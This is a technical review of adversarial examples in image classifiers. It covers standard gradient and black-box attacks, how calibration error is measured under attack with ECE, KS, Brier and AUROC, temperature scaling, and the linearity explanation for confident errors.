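# Confident Errors of Neural Networks on Imperceptibly Perturbed Inputs, and Whether Architecture Affects Them

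## What a confident misclassification is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and the network often gives the wrong label with near certainty. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then used the network to compute a pattern of noise, which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When they added a very faint copy of the pattern to the photograph, the result still looked like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. No pixel value had changed by more than 0.007 on the network's internal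 scale, which is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

The network was therefore much more confident in its error than it had been in the right answer. That matters to anyone who uses confidence as a safety check. A hospital might send a scan to a doctor only when the diagnostic network's confidence is low, and an error made with 99.3% confidence would not be reviewed.

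Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had discovered the effect a year earlier and coined the term "adversarial examples". They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an early image network, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these examples also fooled networks they weren't designed for, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

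### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into numbers that resemble probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 1, for example, into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The class with the largest value is the predicted label, and people call that value the network's confidence. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and this holds for any scores, including scores for pure static. Carlini and Wagner (2016) are careful to say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the output is "treated as" a probability distribution.

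There is an argument for treating a network's confidence as the probability that its answer is correct. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Averaged over the whole population of inputs, this loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. But networks learn from a finite set of examples. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. Training therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, which would mean, for example, that 80 of every 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. The argument also applies only to inputs that resemble the training data, which an attacker has no reason to supply.

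### The budget, and what people can see

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attack may make. They measure the change with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which stays small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget in this norm doesn't limit how many values change. The usual setting for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ budget of 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values may then shift by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range.

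Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker can make any change within this budget. No attack can try every permitted change, so a measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy as typical figures for a network without any defence.

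Papers often call such perturbations imperceptible without testing whether people can see them. In studies that did test this, 8/255 was borderline. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that volunteers viewing face images performed at chance at 4/255 and picked out the altered image 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew that some images were perturbed flagged 27.4% of the perturbed ones at a budget of 8 steps and 42% at 16. They also misjudged more of the clean images at the smaller budget, so part of that 27.4% is probably guesswork. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* that people almost always missed the weakest perturbations and noticed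 stronger ones fairly often.

A norm limit only roughly approximates human perception. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, ran a behavioural study and concluded that no pixel norm fits what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation produces a large norm but leaves an image looking the same. Conversely, a small-norm change that removes a few important edges can alter what a person sees. Norms are also a poor guide to how noticeable a colour change is. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), viewers compared attacked images with originals, and a score of 0.5 would mean no preference for either. A recolouring attack with a very large norm scored 0.437, while conventional pixel noise of matching size scored 0.332.

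*SCOOTER* (2025) showed in human tests that people easily spot images from attacks that work without a limit, so dropping the limit does not solve the problem. LPIPS, a distance that compares a trained network's internal responses to two images, is a more promising substitute. It correlated well with what viewers noticed in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), although Sen and colleagues had found that distances of this general type also fit perception poorly.

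A perturbation within the limit can also change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the CIFAR-10 images that fooled their most robust network at 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on attacked images is about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. A network that confidently gives such an image a new label may be right, but its answer is still counted as an error.

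### The standard attacks

A white-box attack uses the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack sees only its outputs. The simplest white-box attack, and the source of the gibbon, is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

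x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this sort, usually from a random starting point, and moves the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the loss ended at nearly the same level each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

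The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that depends on how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit. The penalty applies until the target's logit exceeds all others by a margin κ, which the attacker can raise to require a more confident error.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box method. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square in the image, keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes, and repeats this with squares that get smaller over time. Because it needs no gradients, it works even on networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

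AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size, a white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 published models. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, by more than 10 points for 13 models. One reason plain PGD had overestimated these models' robustness is that extreme confidence can make the attack fail. When a network gives its label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack began to work on one such network after Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant, which changes no label.

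### Networks and adversarial training

A network's architecture is its layers and how they connect. It doesn't include the weights the network learns or the data, loss, optimiser and schedule used to train it. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so its early layers respond only to local patterns. Residual networks, or ResNets, are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which makes it practical to train a hundred layers or more. WideResNets, common in robustness research, are ResNets with more filters in each layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses a mechanism called attention to mix information between all the patches in every layer. These differences might matter to an attacker. For example, Andriushchenko and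 colleagues start Square Attack from one-pixel-wide vertical stripes because they found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them.

The main defence, adversarial training, changes the recipe and can leave the architecture alone. At each step the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the images the attack has just produced. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two nested parts,

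min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct label. The attack approximates the inner maximum, and training pursues the outer minimum.

Adversarial training can reduce a network's errors much more than its confidence in the errors that remain. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean images and fast-gradient examples, whose perturbations were large enough to see but left the digits legible. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong fell only from 97.6% to 81.4%. Later methods use PGD and much more data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic training images to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record in 2024. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks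 typically have 60% to 70% confidence on the clean CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while standard networks often have 95% or more. Adversarial training evidently lowers networks' confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Two neighbouring problems

Confidently labelling an unrecognisable image is a different failure from the gibbon misclassification. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) randomly mutated images and kept those that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, this produced patterns that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result without any search. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, and 98% of the time it gave some digit a probability above one half. These images have no correct label and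 no original from which to measure a perturbation, so a perturbation budget does not apply to them.

Networks can be overconfident even on clean images, in the sense that their average confidence exceeds their accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues could largely correct this by dividing all logits by a single number, called the temperature, but this doesn't change any predicted label, so a perturbed panda classified as a gibbon would still be classified as one. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, use "overconfidence" to mean a network's average confidence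 in its wrong predictions, which is more useful under attack. The two measures are equal when an attack has reduced accuracy to zero.

### Three views on architecture

Researchers disagree about how much architecture affects confident errors under attack. One view is that it matters little because the causes are common to all networks. Salvatore and colleagues support this view with the finding that, in both ResNets and a vision transformer, the images that a network confidently assigns to a single class extend in nearly every direction of image space. Another view is that layers and wiring do matter, since Grabinski and colleagues found that activation functions (the non-linear step after each layer) and the layers that shrink the image inside the network strongly influence confidence. A third view is that training matters more than layers or wiring. As the main evidence for this, Grabinski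 and colleagues also compared 71 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained counterparts and found that the adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident.

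## How miscalibration under attack is measured

Calibration is about whether confidence matches the chance of being right. Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p between 0 and 1,

P(the predicted label is correct | the confidence is p) = p.

Calibration depends on both the network and the population of images used to measure it. An attack changes that population, so a network can be well calibrated on a clean test set and badly calibrated on perturbed copies of the same images.

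Calibration is also different from accuracy. *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi et al., 2020) mentions a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs how common each class is. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, this classifier would give every class 10% confidence and be right 10% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

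A finite test set is not enough to check the definition directly, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two images receive exactly the same value. Researchers usually group images with similar confidence instead. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width (they use 15) and put each image in the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin Bₘ they compute acc(Bₘ), the share of its images that the network labels correctly, and conf(Bₘ), the average confidence of its images.

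A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. For a perfectly calibrated network the points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that confidence exceeds accuracy. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin holds, so a dramatic gap may come from a handful of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the n images:

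ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images. The network still labels 50 of them correctly, each with confidence 0.60, and labels the other 950 wrongly, each with confidence 0.95. The first group's bin has an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0.40. The second group's bin has an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.95. So

ECE = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.02 + 0.9025 = 0.9225.

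The network's overconfidence, meaning its average confidence on wrong predictions, is 0.95. The 0.02 term comes from the images that the network got right with too little confidence. ECE adds this term to the rest because it counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in both directions.

### When most predictions are wrong

A ten-class network that mislabels every attacked image with confidence 0.10 has an ECE of only 0.10. A confidence of 0.10 is the lowest possible with ten classes, since it means spreading the probability evenly over all of them. Guo and colleagues typically measured an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 for ordinary networks on clean data, so this network's ECE would hardly stand out. Yet every label is wrong, and a user learns nothing from the confidence because it is the same for every image.

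When accuracy is zero, acc(Bₘ) is 0 in every bin, so each gap equals conf(Bₘ). ECE, the weighted sum of these gaps, is then the mean confidence over all images, regardless of how the bins are chosen. Overconfidence has the same value.

Grabinski and colleagues found ECE hard to interpret when they attacked conventionally trained networks with PGD, and they warn that this problem arises whenever accuracy is below 50%. A network that is nearly always wrong, and less confident in its few right answers than in its many wrong ones, can still have a fairly low ECE. Lowering every confidence by 0.01 shows why the 50% mark matters. If right and wrong predictions are in separate bins, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 0.01 for the right ones and shrinks by 0.01 for the wrong ones. ECE therefore falls whenever most predictions are wrong, even though the confidences distinguish right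 predictions from wrong ones no better than before.

The table gives the main measures for four invented networks, each attacked on 1,000 images. Networks A and B are the first and second examples above. The formulas for the remaining columns are below.

| Network | Overconfidence | ECE | MCE | KS | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 50 right at 0.60, 950 wrong at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9225 | 0.95 | 0.8825 | 0.865 | 0 |
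| B: 1,000 wrong at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | undefined |
| C: 50 right at 0.15, 950 wrong at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.195 | 0.096 | 0 |
| D: 50 right at 0.95, 950 wrong at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.335 | 0.35 | 0.3325 | 0.117 | 1 |

Network D is preferable to network C, even though C has the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Discarding D's predictions below 50% confidence removes every error and keeps every correct answer. With C, raising the threshold discards the correct answers before the errors.

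### What the other measures add

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any single bin:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Maximum calibration error (MCE) suits applications where one badly miscalibrated range of confidence could do serious harm, since expected calibration error (ECE) can hide such a range if few images fall in it. But a few images in an otherwise empty bin can determine the MCE. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, a recalibration method reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.54% but raised its MCE from 33.78% to 72.64%. They describe MCE as very sensitive to the binning and less suited to small test sets.

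The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error, which Gupta and colleagues introduced, needs no bins. To compute it, we go through the images from lowest to highest confidence, keeping running totals of the correct predictions and of the confidences, both divided by n. The KS error is the largest difference between the two totals at any point. If a network is overconfident at every level, or underconfident at every level, the difference only grows, and the KS error equals the unbinned calibration error. If it is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, the gaps can cancel. For network A, the totals are 0.05 and 0.03 after the first 50 images, and 0.05 and 0.9325 at the end, so the KS error is 0.8825, a little below the ECE.

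The cancellation can be larger. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 without changing its predicted labels. They lowered its confidence on images it classified correctly and raised it on those it got wrong. The ECE rose to 0.606, but the KS error rose only to 0.497. The difference of about 0.11 is close to the network's error rate of 11.9%, as one would expect if the KS error largely left out the increased confidence on misclassified images. A KS error well below the ECE is therefore a sign that a network is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

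The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Network A scores 0.05 × 0.40² + 0.95 × 0.95² ≈ 0.865. The score needs neither bins nor sorting. It is a useful overall grade because it combines calibration with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but a poor score doesn't show which of the two is poor. In this simple form, network B gets an excellent score of 0.01. The full multi-class version adds up the squared differences for every class, where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Network B then scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, the same as any ten-class network that spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Network A, if it also has ten classes, scores about 1.7 to 1.8 out of a possible 2. Because the two versions can give such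 different scores, papers should say which one they use.

Overconfidence is the measure closest to the subject of confident errors. Grabinski and colleagues pair it with underconfidence, the average of 1 minus the confidence on correct predictions. If o and u stand for the two, then

|o · P(wrong) − u · P(right)| ≤ ECE.

The left-hand side is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which for network A is 0.9325 − 0.05 = 0.8825. Overconfidence alone doesn't show how often a network is wrong. It is also averaged over different images for different networks. If one network withstands an attack on 60% of the images and another on none, the first network's average covers only the 40% it misclassifies, which are probably the harder ones. An average of 0.5 could mean that all errors have middling confidence, or that half of them are made with near certainty.

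The last measure, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong predictions accepted as the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates correct from wrong predictions perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong predictions tend to have higher confidence than correct ones, as they do for networks A and C. This happens in practice. Grabinski and colleagues found that conventionally trained networks under PGD were on average more confident when wrong than when right.

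AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their size. If a network has 99% confidence in every correct answer and 98% in every error, its AUROC is 1, but a user who reads 98% as the probability of a correct answer will be badly misled. AUROC is undefined when there are no correct predictions and unreliable when there are only a few. The result also varies with the choice of predictions to compare. Grabinski and colleagues compute it once with correct and wrong predictions from the same attacked set, and once with correct predictions on clean images and errors on attacked ones. The second version tests whether low confidence could signal an attack, and it can still be computed when an attack leaves no correct predictions.

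### Bins and sample size

The measured ECE depends partly on choices unrelated to the network, such as the number of bins. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, the first labelled 0 and the second labelled 1. A network that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs move to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, the exact calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, because each output now belongs to a single input whose label is certain. Sorting the outputs into equal-width bins removes this error if the number of bins is odd, because both outputs fall in the middle bin, but not if it is even, because a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them.

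Real networks are less extreme, but the number of bins can still change which one ranks as better calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports neural networks whose ranking by the usual confidence error with 5 bins was the reverse of their ranking with 2,000. One cause is that opposite errors inside a bin cancel, as *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) points out. Network A's ECE would be 0.8825 instead of 0.9225 if all its predictions were in a single bin.

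Small samples have the opposite effect. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated network with a realistic spread of confidences, based on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each and computed the ECE with the usual 15 bins. The true error was zero, but the measured ECE was consistently large. In a bin with few images, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling out. Researchers may be tempted to use only a few hundred images when an attack is slow to run. Because the bias is largest for the best-calibrated networks, this can make a well-calibrated architecture look more like a poorly calibrated one.

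Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when each bin held the same number of images than when the bins had equal width, and they found that the best number of bins grew with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on the bias for both kinds of bins and uses them to find the number of bins that keeps it smallest.

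Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins automatically. Their method adds equal-sized bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It picked the best recalibration method for 7 of 10 networks, compared with 3 for standard ECE. But it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is reasonable on clean data and often false under attack. On network A it would stop at a single bin, because the more confident predictions are the wrong ones.

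According to Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, no method can estimate calibration error from data without assuming something about how accuracy varies with confidence, and continuity is not enough. They use a finite sample to calculate an upper limit on the error, assuming that accuracy doesn't rise and fall too much in total as confidence increases. For attacked networks, this seems safer than assuming that accuracy rises with confidence, because it holds equally well if accuracy only falls.

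### Measures that avoid fixed bins

Błasiok and colleagues instead measure the distance from calibration, which they define as the average amount the confidences would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In their example with two inputs, outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 are only 0.001 from perfect calibration, while the ECE is 0.499. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this measure is stable because a small change in the outputs changes the distance by at most the same amount.

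The exact distance is hard to compute, and it depends on the inputs as well as on the predictions and labels. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on predictions and labels can at best determine the distance up to a square, so a true distance of 0.01 might appear as 0.1. Two of the measures they study achieve this accuracy, and they recommend one of them for practical use, the interval calibration error, which uses bins of random width and position. For researchers who want to keep ordinary bins, they suggest getting an upper bound on the distance by shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result.

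SmoothECE is easier to use. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, average each prediction's difference between outcome and confidence with those of predictions at similar confidence, giving closer neighbours more weight. They then average the absolute values of the smoothed differences. Users don't choose the smoothing width, because the method finds the width that equals the resulting error (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). The same smoothing gives a reliability diagram without bins. In one demonstration, the 15-bin ECE was 0.161 and the SmoothECE was 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

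*V-ECE* (2026) describes yet another way to do without bins, which measures how much a network's predictions would improve under the best possible recalibration.

These measures fix the instability, but they don't solve the problem with low accuracy. At zero accuracy, the distance from calibration and SmoothECE both equal mean confidence, as ECE does. For network A both are 0.8825, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The nearest calibrated predictor in that case reports 0.05 for every image, which matches the network's accuracy but doesn't help identify the 50 correct answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), which deals with clean data, recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, roughly how much information the predictions give beyond the overall average. SmoothECE diagrams, which leave out sharpness,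 made two recalibration methods much harder to compare.

### Architecture and temperature on clean data

Guo and colleagues used ECE to find out why modern networks had become badly calibrated. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, first varying the depth (number of layers) with 64 filters per layer, then varying the width (filters per layer) with 14 layers. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals inside the network to make training easier, also worsened the calibration of a six-layer convolutional network, though it slightly improved accuracy.

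Calibration also varied with weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights. A 110-layer ResNet trained with less weight decay had a higher ECE, and more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration, and all of these results are for clean images.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

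pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The logits 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier example give probabilities of about 74%, 16% and 10% at T = 2, instead of 94%, 5% and 2% at T = 1. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and the probabilities approach an even split as T grows. Very small values of T push confidence towards 100%. Guo and colleagues choose T by keeping the trained weights fixed and minimising the cross-entropy loss on a separate validation set, which takes a fraction of a second.

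Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, with about ten thousand adjustable parameters instead of one, overfitted the validation images and gave the same network an ECE of 25.49%. Temperature scaling reduced the old 5-layer network's ECE from 4.85% to 2.02%. The old network therefore looked much better calibrated than the ResNet before scaling, but slightly worse afterwards. Most of the difference had come from the overall size of the logits. Comparisons of architectures by ECE should therefore include figures from before and after temperature scaling, or they may show little more than which network has larger logits.

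### Why a clean temperature can fail under attack

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, which an attacker deliberately violates. The temperature reflects how often the network is right at a given logit size on clean images, but the attacker looks for images that the network mislabels with large logits. In a two-class problem, an error with 95% confidence corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the gap to 1.96, which still gives 88% confidence.

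Changes in the images can worsen calibration even without an attacker. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with increasing motion blur, and calibration error generally rose for every method, including ordinary temperature scaling. A deliberate attack should raise it further. Obadinma and colleagues tried temperature scaling and many other defences against attacks on confidence, and concluded that significant limitations remain.

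Confident errors can also be found among unaltered images. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) first calibrated their classifiers with temperature scaling. They then looked for images whose predicted label flipped under a perturbation that was unusually small for the network's confidence, and checked whether the original prediction was wrong. Their score was the number of errors found divided by the number that the confidences implied, counting only predictions above 65% confidence. A score of 1 would mean no more errors than expected, and their search scored higher. Calibration is an average over all images, so it gives no guarantee about a subset chosen for its fragility. By the same formula, network A would score 950 / 47.5 = 20.

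Fitting the temperature on attacked images instead doesn't solve the problem, because that temperature would suit one attack at one budget and would probably make the network underconfident on clean images. If the attack has reduced accuracy to zero, changing the temperature can lower ECE only toward 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes this limit is 0.10, and the result is network B.

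Temperature can also change how strong an attack appears to be, because extreme confidence can leave PGD without a useful gradient. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a solution in which the attacker fits a separate temperature on validation images, uses it to search for adversarial examples, and then gives them to the original network.

### What a comparison of architectures should report

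A useful comparison reports at least accuracy, average confidence on correct predictions, average confidence on wrong ones, ECE and AUROC, for both clean and attacked images. Accuracy should come first because it determines how to read the other measures. When it is below 50%, the two confidence averages and AUROC deserve more weight than ECE. If an attack leaves almost no correct predictions, AUROC should compare errors on attacked images with correct predictions on clean ones. ECE should be reported with the number and type of bins and the number of images. SmoothECE is a good addition where the choice of bins might change the ranking.

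The report must also name the attack, its norm and budget, and whether the attacker was trying to change labels or confidence. The figures hold only for the attacks tried unless there is a certified bound, which is an upper limit on the calibration error that any attack within the budget could cause. Finally, the report should state the temperature applied to each network, the images used to fit it, and any separate temperature used in the attack.

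## How a small perturbation produces a confident error

A change of 8/255 to each pixel is barely visible, but it can move a network's logits by several units because the effects of thousands of small changes can add up. The network's confidence in the wrong label depends on how far the attack continues after the label changes and on how large training has made the logits.

### Many small changes add up

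The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. Let g be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class:

g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

Here the xᵢ are the pixel values, the wᵢ are weights and b is a constant. The label is right when g is positive and wrong when g is negative, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|g|)). A perturbation δ changes g by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by lowering every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raising every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then reduces g by ε|wᵢ|, and the total reduction is

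ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε · n · m,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose that m is 0.05 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. A single pixel can then change g by only about 0.0016, but all of them together change it by 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8. If the classifier was right with g = 2, which is a confidence of 0.88, the attack takes g to −2.8. The classifier now gives the wrong label with a confidence of 0.94. (On a real image the shift is usually a little smaller, because a pixel that is already black can't get any darker.)

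For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model, a type of linear classifier, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, which is large enough to see. The perturbation didn't resemble any feature that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

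Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to small perturbations. Most use units such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the fast-gradient direction, a deep network's logits changed in straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner checked 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the wrong class's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns a steady rise in a logit into an S-shaped rise in confidence, so a network can go from confidently right to confidently wrong over a short distance.

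Networks without linear units fail differently. An RBF unit's response fades as the input moves away from one stored pattern in any direction. At a budget of 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 1.2% (its outputs needn't add up to 1), while a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% with an average confidence of 79.3%. This supports the linear account, but the RBF network was not a practical alternative. Its average confidence was only 60.6% even on clean digits, and every deeper RBF network Goodfellow and colleagues built that resisted attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

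### The attack's goal sets the confidence

In the worked example, the two classes tie when ε is about 3.3/255. Once an attack passes this point, the label has changed, and the rest of the perturbation budget only increases the network's confidence in the wrong class.

| Budget | g | Label | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | right | 0.88 |
| 2/255 | 0.8 | right | 0.69 |
| 3.3/255 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
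| 4/255 | −0.4 | wrong | 0.60 |
| 8/255 | −2.8 | wrong | 0.94 |
| 16/255 | −7.6 | wrong | 0.9995 |

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) describes attacks as a trade-off between a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so they end close to the boundary between two classes. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD search for the largest loss within a set perturbation size, ε.

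Fixed-budget attacks have two opposite-sounding names. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence" attacks because they reduce confidence in the correct label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls them "maximum-confidence" attacks because they raise confidence in a wrong one. These goals are equivalent with two classes but can differ with more, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. If that probability falls to 0.001, the loss is 6.9 whether one wrong class has nearly all the rest or two wrong classes have almost half each. Ordinary PGD, which maximizes this loss, therefore tends to produce confident errors but does not directly maximize confidence in a wrong label.

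Minimum-norm attacks can also produce fairly confident errors. DeepFool, one such attack, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports an average confidence of 73.45% for DeepFool's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 79.59% on ImageNet. No class can have more than 50% confidence at a tie, so these examples must lie some way past the boundary. The last step probably overshoots, and even a slight overshoot can raise confidence a lot where the logits change steeply.

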